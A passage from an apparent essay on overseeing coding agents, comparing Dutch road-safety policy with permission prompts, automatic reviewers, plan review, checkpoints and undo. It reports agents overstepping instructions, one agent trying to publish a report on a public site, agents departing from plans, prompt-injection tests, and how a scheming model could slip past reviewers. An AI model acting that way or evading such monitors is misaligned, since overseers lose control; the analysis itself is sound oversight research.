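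The government then set a target of halving road deaths by 2010 and adopted a programme called Sustainable Safety. Planners sorted roads into types, each with its own speed limit and a distinctive design that showed drivers how fast to go. They separated vehicles of very different weights, or slowed them down where they had to mix. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of city roads with a limit of 30 kilometres per hour rose from 15% to 70%, and the death rate fell by 5.3% a year, compared with 1.8% in the preceding decade.

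These policies combine contesting and shaping. A separated cycle track helps a rival to the car by making cycling safer and more attractive. A lower speed limit on a road still used mostly by drivers makes the car less dangerous, which is shaping. Much of Sustainable Safety is shaping too, although the safeguards are in the road rather than the car. A narrow, winding street is a largely passive safeguard because it slows drivers without relying on them to remember the limit. The closest equivalent for an agent is a database that blocks bulk deletions by any agent.

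### How much of the decline came from contesting

At first sight, the fall in Dutch road deaths suggests that contesting the car worked. Evans compared road deaths in 26 countries with each country's worst year. Deaths in both the United States and the Netherlands peaked in 1972, and by 2011 they had fallen by 41% in the United States and 81% in the Netherlands. If the United States had matched the Dutch decline, about 22,000 fewer Americans would have died in 2011.

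But the same data include several countries with similar declines.

| Country | Worst year | Deaths that year | Deaths in 2011 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1972 | 54,589 | 32,367 | 41% |
| Netherlands | 1972 | 3,506 | 661 | 81% |
| Austria | 1972 | 3,027 | 523 | 83% |
| Germany | 1970 | 21,332 | 4,009 | 81% |
| France | 1972 | 18,113 | 3,963 | 78% |
| Spain | 1989 | 9,344 | 2,060 | 78% |
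| Great Britain | 1966 | 7,985 | 1,901 | 76% |

People in these other countries cycle much less than the Dutch. If Austria and Spain could achieve roughly the same decline without a comparable revival of cycling, the 81% decline is a poor measure of what contesting the car achieved. The United States is the outlier in this comparison.

Differences in how much people drive also seem to explain little of the gap. Evans estimates that faster growth in travel could account for about 17% of the difference between the American and British declines, but he makes no such estimate for the Netherlands.

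Leon Robertson, who had compared regulated and unregulated American cars in 1981, argues in *Science and public health principles used to reduce road deaths* (2014) that comparing countries without adjusting for their risk factors and policies reveals nothing about why deaths fell. An expert committee studied other countries' safety programmes for the National Academies' *Achieving Traffic Safety Goals in the United States*, and in most cases could not fully verify the results that national safety agencies reported.

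The timing of the Dutch decline gives somewhat more support to contesting the car. In Evans's data, Dutch deaths fell by 39% between 1972 and 1979, when the protests were at their height. Over the same period, deaths fell by 25% in France and 28% in Austria, but by 44% in Finland. The Dutch also made seat belts compulsory in the 1970s, and the oil crisis discouraged driving. Planners were redesigning streets one neighbourhood at a time, so the new designs can hardly explain most of such a rapid national fall.

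Since 2000, the improvement has come mainly from safer car travel. Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025* gives the number of deaths by type of road user:

| Road users | Deaths in 2000 | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in passenger cars | 543 | 228 |
| Cyclists | 233 | 281 |
| Others | 390 | 250 |
| Total | 1,166 | 759 |

Car occupants account for more than three quarters of the net fall in deaths, while cyclist deaths rose. Safer roads, enforcement and the kinds of in-car features that Kahane studied probably all contributed to the fall. European law sets minimum safety requirements for vehicles, so Dutch drivers got many of these features regardless of their government's bicycle policy.

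The Dutch did not give up driving either. Road traffic emitted only 2.2% less carbon dioxide in 2025 than in 2015, according to Statistics Netherlands' *CO2 emissions from road traffic fall for the first time since pandemic*. Emissions don't track distance driven exactly, especially as engines become more efficient and some drivers switch to electric cars, but a large move away from driving would probably have reduced them more.

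### What happened to people outside the car

The best evidence for the Dutch approach is about pedestrians and cyclists, whom in-car safety features mostly left out. *The Growing Gap in Pedestrian and Cyclist Fatality Rates* (Buehler and Pucher, 2021) compared the United States with the Netherlands, Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2018. Pedestrian deaths per head fell by 23% in the United States and by 66% to 80% in the other countries. Cyclist deaths per head fell by 22% in the United States and by 55% to 68% in the others.

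Deaths per head can fall because people have stopped walking or cycling, so risk per kilometre better measures whether walking and cycling are still safe. In 2018, American pedestrians were 5 to 10 times as likely to die per kilometre as those in the four European countries, and American cyclists 4 to 7 times as likely. The gap has probably widened since. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths* that the American pedestrian death rate per head rose by 50% between 2013 and 2022, while the median rate in 27 other rich countries fell by about 25%.

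Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of contesting the car. The United Kingdom also had a large decline, although cycling is much less common there than in the Netherlands. Buehler and Pucher list better infrastructure for walking and cycling as a possible cause, but also lower urban speed limits, less driving, smaller cars, and better driver training and enforcement. Several of these make the car less dangerous to others without replacing it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a country can protect people outside the car than that it must promote a rival to do so.

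A rival has its own risks. *Dutch road safety in an international perspective*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, reports more cyclist deaths per head in the Netherlands than in any other country it compared, partly because the Dutch cycle so much. Per kilometre cycled, the Netherlands ranked sixth safest of the ten countries with comparable data, behind Norway, Denmark, Germany, Sweden and Belgium. Decades of investment have made Dutch cycling far safer than American cycling, but only average by European standards.

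More cycling can also mean more deaths. The Netherlands had 759 road deaths in 2025, the most since 2007. Dutch News' *Traffic deaths peak, sharp rise among elderly male cyclists* (2026) quotes a researcher at the statistics office who attributes the rise largely to more people cycling, especially older people. Of the cyclists who died between 2019 and 2022, 32% fell without colliding with anything, according to Statistics Netherlands' *684 road traffic deaths in 2023*. American statistics would exclude these deaths because no motor vehicle was involved, so Evans's comparison understates how well the Dutch did.

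Another 42% of the cyclists died in collisions with a car or van. People who choose the rival can therefore still be harmed by the dominant paradigm. So could an office manager who uses an augmentation tool but whose bank and suppliers use agents.

Making a rival safer can also make it less popular. Evans explains that the Dutch do not require cyclists to wear helmets because a requirement would reduce cycling, which has other benefits. Those benefits, such as exercise and cheap transport, are a reason to support cycling even if it does little to reduce road deaths. Some advocates of augmentation could similarly argue that it has benefits besides safety, since many programmers already put agents aside when they want to learn.

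The Dutch campaigners kept cycling a practical choice in a country where most people could also drive, an achievement that death counts do not measure. They had the advantage of starting while cycling was still an ordinary habit, so they could protect and improve an existing rival to the car instead of having to create one. Augmentation may be losing that advantage among programmers, far fewer of whom now use only non-autonomous AI tools.

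## Approving single actions: permission prompts and automatic reviewers

Permission prompts are an active safeguard, so they protect only users who read them. Makers of coding agents now also offer a passive version, in which a second AI model reviews each action and asks a person only in some cases.

### How a permission prompt works

Suppose the agent moving the small firm's customer records has finished exporting them. To clean up, it proposes the command `rm -r exports`, which deletes the folder "exports" and everything in it. The model behind the agent only produces the text of this command. A surrounding program has to run it, and that program can check the command first.

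The program first compares the command with a set of rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes three types. An allow rule lets a matching action run, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule forces a prompt. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the mode the user has chosen. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files without asking but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

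The user then sees the text of the command and can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and choose not to see similar prompts again. An approved command runs immediately. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way or wait for new instructions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs fewer permission prompts because it runs in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically confines the agent to the current project, and network access is off by default. The agent needs approval only to go beyond these limits.

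Permission prompts often give users too little information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds uninformative approvals in 31 of them. The prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that script contains. The command `rm -r exports` can look routine even when the folder holds the only complete copy of some records.

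### How an automatic reviewer works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most of the approval decisions that the user would otherwise make. Permission rules still apply first. File reads and most edits inside the project folder need no review, and the second model judges nearly everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code resumes asking the user. Users can write "ask" rules for actions they always want to decide themselves.

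Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a dangerous action. The reviewer also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read. This protects it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, but it also removes useful context. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

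The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about anything the first flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage releases some dangerous actions that the first flagged. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% with the second stage added.

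OpenAI's auto-review leaves Codex's sandbox unchanged but has a separate agent, instead of the user, answer requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have prompted the user under manual approval, but the reviewer checked them instead and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

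### The test with 1,053 testers

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how carefully people would have read the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this question. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

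The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught six. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

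Using both a person and the automatic reviewer would have caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer catches alone, and the person has to answer every prompt. Replacing the person with the reviewer cuts the dangerous commands that get through from 910 to 116, or by 87%. If these commands all do similar damage, the expected harm from them in the harm identity falls by the same proportion.

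The testers added little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. The combined figure also assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a reviewer. They might read more carefully if they saw only a few doubtful requests, or less carefully if they relied on the reviewer to catch mistakes.

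The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

One possible reason is that the testers weren't working in their own code. A developer might look harder at a command that could destroy a week of their own work. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject proposed plans far more often. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

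Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was testing its own product and used the findings to justify making auto mode the default. The developer Simon Willison has long warned about the security of coding agents. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points to the 11% it misses and asks for more independent confirmation.

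### Approval fatigue in everyday work

Survey evidence also suggests that developers give many prompts little attention. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed agent-written code and how often they approved agents' actions without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

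The share of developers who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

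Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, so prompts may get the least attention from the people whose agents do the most. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were more careful about four of the seven types of action. All these figures come from volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, so actual habits may well be worse.

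*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix of habits among 107 software practitioners. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

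But people also ration their attention. In the same survey, 77% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible response to too many prompts, but it gives little protection against a dangerous command that looks routine.

Attention also seems to fall when people review agents' finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed meaningfully became more likely to approve. The analysis, which also considered how much effort reviewers put into their comments, pointed to habituation more than to well-founded trust in the agents' reliability.

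In other conditions, people can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds, each supervising an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

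Yan's participants had several advantages. They answered all the prompts in less than two and a half minutes on average, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had more reason to stay alert than in a long session with one dangerous command. They may also have wanted some of the unrequested actions they approved, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 approved.

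For a second group, a model handled eight of the actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500, and argues that each extra request reduces the attention the safeguard depends on. The argument is based on modelling, not tests with people, though the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with it.

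### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

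Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally harmful. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 50 of which caused serious unintended harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they also flagged 750 harmless sessions in manual mode and 2,050 in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 50 out of 800 (about 6.3%) in manual mode and 50 out of 2,100 (about 2.4%) in auto mode.

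Anthropic doesn't give the overall flagging rates that would settle this. Users also chose their mode, so those in auto mode may have had different tasks or skills. These problems could hide a larger benefit from auto mode just as easily as create a false one. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, though it covers real work.

### When the danger is not obvious

The dangerous commands in the experiment were meant to be recognisable as such. In everyday work, an otherwise harmless command can do harm because the user meant something narrower. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested automatic reviewers on such cases in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the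 user's own files, but the agent proposes to delete a colleague's, and the reviewer approves.

The reviewers approved most of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed: 54% in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so the reviewers had little basis for enforcing those rules.

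Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its scope, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which project. They ran the reviewers again on the same actions.

| Reviewer | Excessive actions approved: original request | Excessive actions approved: scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
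| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the earlier figures because the researchers repeated the test. Claude Code's results are the least certain because they rest on only 24 excessive actions.

Stating the scope helped much more than using a stronger model. With a stronger reviewer, Codex and Qwen Code approved at least as many excessive actions as before. Claude Code approved one excessive action instead of ten, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage of the review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It therefore also blocked many more permitted actions.

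The benchmark is ambiguous by design, so its miss rates don't show how often reviewers fail in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't test people on the same actions. The user presumably knows whose files they meant, which is an advantage over the reviewer, but that helps only if the user reads the prompt closely and the prompt shows whose files the command would delete.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in an earlier version of its reviewer. In most of the real cases it missed, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

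To see how auto mode handles deliberate attacks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on synthetic ones. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about what it was protecting. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with the reviewer off, so the models resisted almost all the attacks by themselves and the test provides little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

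The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, which suggests that the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A reviewer's catch rate evidently depends a great deal on who designs the test. Trębacz and colleagues report a catch rate of 99.3% in OpenAI's own evaluation, which used different attacks and probably a different version of the reviewer.

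### Is an automatic reviewer still human oversight?

One answer is yes, because people still control the agent in other ways. The user sets the task, writes the rules, can interrupt the agent and hears about repeated blocks. According to Anthropic, the reviewer also enforces limits that users state in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer stops the agent from uploading its changes until the user lifts the ban. On this view, people still oversee the agent, but not at the moment of each action, which fits the phrase "without synchronous human oversight" in OpenAI's title. Little is lost by this change if the person approving each action would be tired and catch one dangerous command in 20.

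The other answer is no, because no person decides any of the 713 requests that OpenAI's reviewer approves. The company that makes the agent also supplies the reviewer and writes its default rules, so much of the judgment passes from the user to the company. Unlike one person's lapse, a flaw in the reviewer can also affect all its users at once.

The reviewer may also fail in the cases that most worry AI safety researchers. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

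The two answers differ over what oversight is for. The evidence favours automatic review as a way to stop obviously dangerous actions, especially in long sessions. If oversight is also meant to keep decisions with the user, automatic review gives up much of that control. Many users, however, were barely exercising it through prompts.

Users may have more influence before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues reran whole tasks with the scope stated, the agents proposed no excessive actions in 384 attempts. A clear statement of scope therefore not only raises the catch rate but also lowers p, the term in the harm identity for the chance that an action is harmful. Yet auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which could reveal a missing limit.

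Getting people to set limits in advance can be difficult. Yan asked a third group to choose a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. In 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than the group that was asked about every action. These rules covered broad categories, whereas in the other experiment researchers used the answer key to write scope statements specific to each task. Neither study tested whether users could write such specific limits themselves.

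## Readable plans, checkpoints and undo

When Yan asked people to set limits for an agent in advance, they mostly put off the decision. A readable plan makes that decision easier because the agent drafts a proposal and the person only has to correct it. Checkpoints and undo deal with faults that appear after the person has approved the plan.

### What a plan contains

The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode. The agent explores the project, drafts a plan and waits. The developer can ask for changes, and in some tools edit the plan directly, before letting the agent start.

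A list of steps is not enough for a good review because it doesn't show what the agent failed to look up. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. One described a plan that could not have worked because it overlooked a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its wiki.

The researchers then built Waypoint, a code editor add-on that makes agents write plans in a fixed format. The right-hand column below applies the main parts of that format to the small firm's customer records.

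| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The intended result and what the plan excludes | Move 4,000 records, but keep the old database |
| Research boundary | What the agent inspected and what it could not reach | Read both databases, but not the staff's emails |
| Assumptions | Each premise, with the evidence for it | Same name and address means same customer (no evidence) |
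| Decisions | The chosen approach and the rejected alternatives | Merge duplicates automatically instead of listing them |
| Steps | The changes to each file or account | Export, match fields, merge, load |
| Tests of success | Checks that the agent can run, and others that a person must judge | Nobody who refused marketing has the consent box ticked |

The manager in the original example approved the line about merging records because it looked sensible. The words "no evidence" might have prompted a second look.

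A developer using Waypoint can comment on a passage, reject an assumption or decision, rewrite the text or add a test. The agent receives all of this as one request and writes a new version, and the old version stays on file. Waypoint treats any assumption that the developer doesn't reject as accepted. This avoids a long series of confirmations, but an assumption nobody read also counts as approved.

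### How well people review plans

Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, tested an agent called HULA on its own engineers in 2024. HULA drafts a plan listing which files to change and how, and an engineer must approve the plan before HULA writes any code. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 663 tasks. HULA produced plans for 527 of them, and engineers approved 433 of the plans, or 82%. It then generated code for 376 tasks. Engineers submitted the code for colleagues' review for 95 of these tasks, and 56 of the submissions became part of the product.

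The plan review stopped 18% of the tasks that reached it, while the engineers' first look at the code stopped 75%. In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description. The 18% and 41% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of people, and engineers could edit a plan before approving it. Still, many engineers probably approved doubtful plans because it took little effort to see what code came out. HULA used GPT-4, and a current model would presumably get more of its code accepted.

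A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how many faults people notice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had faults. Of the people who saw these plans but couldn't edit them, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task and the group.

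Editing clearly improved only one of the flawed plans, which had put two currency trades into a single step, so that the agent carried out only one. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, compared with 10% and 13% in the two groups that could edit it. But people also made good plans worse. When the task was to set an alarm, 95% and 89% succeeded in the two groups that had to accept the agent's correct plan, compared with 75% and 82% in the two that could edit it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. If newer agents write better plans, people will have fewer faults to fix and will be more likely to make a correct plan worse when they edit.

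Felder and colleagues tested whether a better plan format helps. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The plans were for new features in a bookmark manager that none of the developers knew. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
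| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers using Waypoint spent more of their effort on substance and were more willing to let the agent proceed. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, yet they did no better in a short quiz about the project and the plan. With only three questions and 16 people, the quiz could easily have missed a real difference, but the study gives no firm evidence that developers were more confident because they knew more.

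The plans also made no measurable difference to whether the software worked. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, and so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. However, the tests were incomplete, and one agent passed despite skipping the planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

### Why users reject 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. One explanation is that people pay more attention to plans. Developers in the Waypoint study spent about eight minutes on an ordinary plan, including the agent's revisions, while Yan's participants spent less than nine seconds on each approval prompt.

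But a plan also contains many more things to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of individual decisions, whether they meet them in a prompt or in a plan. If a plan contains 16 independent decisions, the chance of at least one objection is:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

Users could therefore reject 39% of plans without looking any harder at each decision.

Many objections are matters of taste. In the Waypoint study's ordinary plan mode, only 7 of 54 requests corrected or added to what the software should do. Rejecting a plan may also just be a convenient way to ask for a revision before the agent has done any work.

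In a fair test, researchers would insert a dangerous step into a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands, and count how many people noticed. The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to this, and most of its participants trusted the flawed plans. The 39% figure is good evidence that people use plans to redirect agents, but weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous plan.

### What holds the agent to its plan

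Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When reviewing the result, five of them relied on the approved plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan."

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, so these habits may not be typical. They also gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and left little to watch. Agents now run for much longer without stopping, which makes watching them more useful but also more tedious.

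Relying on an accepted plan is risky because, in most products, it is just more text in the agent's instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that a standard plan helped it solve more problems. Reminding the agent of the plan at intervals reduced violations. But the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan, so approving a plan carelessly can leave the user worse off.

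Agents follow standing instructions unevenly too. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions that developers wrote for agents in project files. Average compliance was 59.8%, and most instructions were either always or never followed. This suggests that repeating an instruction may not help much if the agent tends to ignore it.

In the Waypoint study, agents kept 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in ordinary plans. One developer had asked the agent to create shared code instead of changing 83 places separately. The agent created it, used it once and then edited the other places individually, across 34 files. Six of the seven broken commitments in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or working in stages. Waypoint tells agents to attach evidence to each test, which may explain much of the difference, though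 the two sets of commitments were not closely matched.

A second program can watch for departures from the plan and correct the agent. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), this reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Some successful runs still departed from the plan, apparently for good reason. An agent that could never depart from its plan would get stuck whenever the plan was wrong.

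Software outside the agent can enforce some parts of a plan. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification of what agents may do, which the surrounding system enforces without relying on the agents to restrain themselves. If an approved plan names two files, for example, the system could let the agent write only to those two. This part of the plan would then be a passive safeguard. The system couldn't enforce an instruction such as "keep the father and son separate" in this way, because it would have to know who they are.

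The approval also has to refer to a fixed text. In the development system that *AppLooper* (2026) describes, every check and approval applies to one version of the work. If the agent changes something afterwards, the owner's approval doesn't cover the change.

### Where the agent should stop

People review a plan before the agent has found out anything by doing the work, and checkpoints let them look again later. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent ran automatically, 6% and 3% of people got the right result, compared with 23% and 22% when they could correct each step. Correcting steps helped, but more than three quarters of people still got the wrong result.

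The simplest way to choose stopping points is by stage. *iReDev* (2025) describes a team of agents that writes requirements for new software and pauses for confirmation after each main document. Stops like these are predictable, but an agent may do something irreversible during a stage.

Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends that agents stop for approval before high-risk or irreversible actions, and pass decisions to a person when they are uncertain. The stakes are usually a better guide to when to stop, because a designer can list actions such as payments and deletions in advance, whereas the agent has to recognise its own uncertainty. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and very confident about them.

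Another reason to stop is that an early mistake can waste everything the agent does afterwards, so it makes sense to check before a resource-intensive step. Some users of Cocoa, a research assistant that puts a shared plan into the user's document, paused it for this reason. Each step in a Cocoa plan is assigned to either the person or the agent, and the agent stops when it reaches one of the person's steps. Users can therefore create checkpoints by assigning steps to themselves.

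Feng, August and colleagues (2024) compared their system, Cocoa, with a chat assistant that used the same model. The 16 researchers who tried both edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median score of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the chat assistant) but no more useful. In these short sessions they gave most steps to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially close reading and decisions about the direction of the research.

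*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists Cocoa among systems whose evaluations found human involvement better than full autonomy. That overstates the result, because Cocoa's evaluation compared it with a chat assistant and didn't measure how many errors the researchers who used it caught.

Each checkpoint uses some of the person's attention, so adding more is not always better. *Loop Engineering* (2026) therefore concentrates human review at a few consequential points and records each time the work passes one. Agents cannot yet be relied on to choose such points themselves. Wang and colleagues propose control points but note that nobody has a principled way for agents to find them.

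### What undo can and cannot restore

A rollback point is a saved copy of files or data, or a log of changes to them, that software can use to restore their earlier state. It covers only what that software controls.

| Effect | What rollback can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted file | Restore the saved copy | Loss of good changes made since |
| Changed database records | Restore the old values | Decisions that people made using the wrong ones |
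| Sent message | Nothing | The recipient has read it, though a correction may help |
| Payment | Correct the firm's own accounts | The money is gone unless the recipient or bank returns it |
| Leaked password | Nothing, but the owner can change it | Whatever somebody did with it first |
| Leaked personal data | Nothing | Copies that other people have made |

Anthropic's severity scale for agents' actions runs from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, Anthropic could have deleted the page, but not any copies other people had made.

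Undoing changes can also destroy work. A common programming command returns a project to an earlier version and discards any changes the developer hasn't saved in the project's history. Auto mode's reviewer now gets information on whether such changes exist before it allows or blocks the command.

Someone also has to notice the fault while the rollback point still exists. The share of damage that undo removes is roughly:

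share that is reversible × share that someone notices in time

If 80% of the damage is reversible and people notice 60% of that reversible damage in time, undo removes 48% of the total. This is close to the rollback row in the first section's table, which halves s, the average damage. For leaked data, the reversible share is near zero, so noticing quickly hardly helps.

Undo may make people less careful about plans. Five of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later. That is reasonable when the agent is only editing files, but it is a poor habit when the plan includes a step that can't be undone, such as emailing every customer.

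### Four faults in a ten-step task

Suppose the small firm asks an agent to raise prices by 5% for its 400 subscribers. The manager reviews the plan before the agent starts, and the product has two checkpoints and a rollback point.

1. Read the price list and customer records.
2. Find customers whose contracts fix their price.
3. Calculate new prices for the others. *Checkpoint: the manager reviews the prices.*
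4. Save a rollback point and write the new prices to the database.
5. Update the prices on the website.
6. Draft a letter to customers.
7. Fill in each customer's name and price. *Checkpoint: the manager reviews the letters.*
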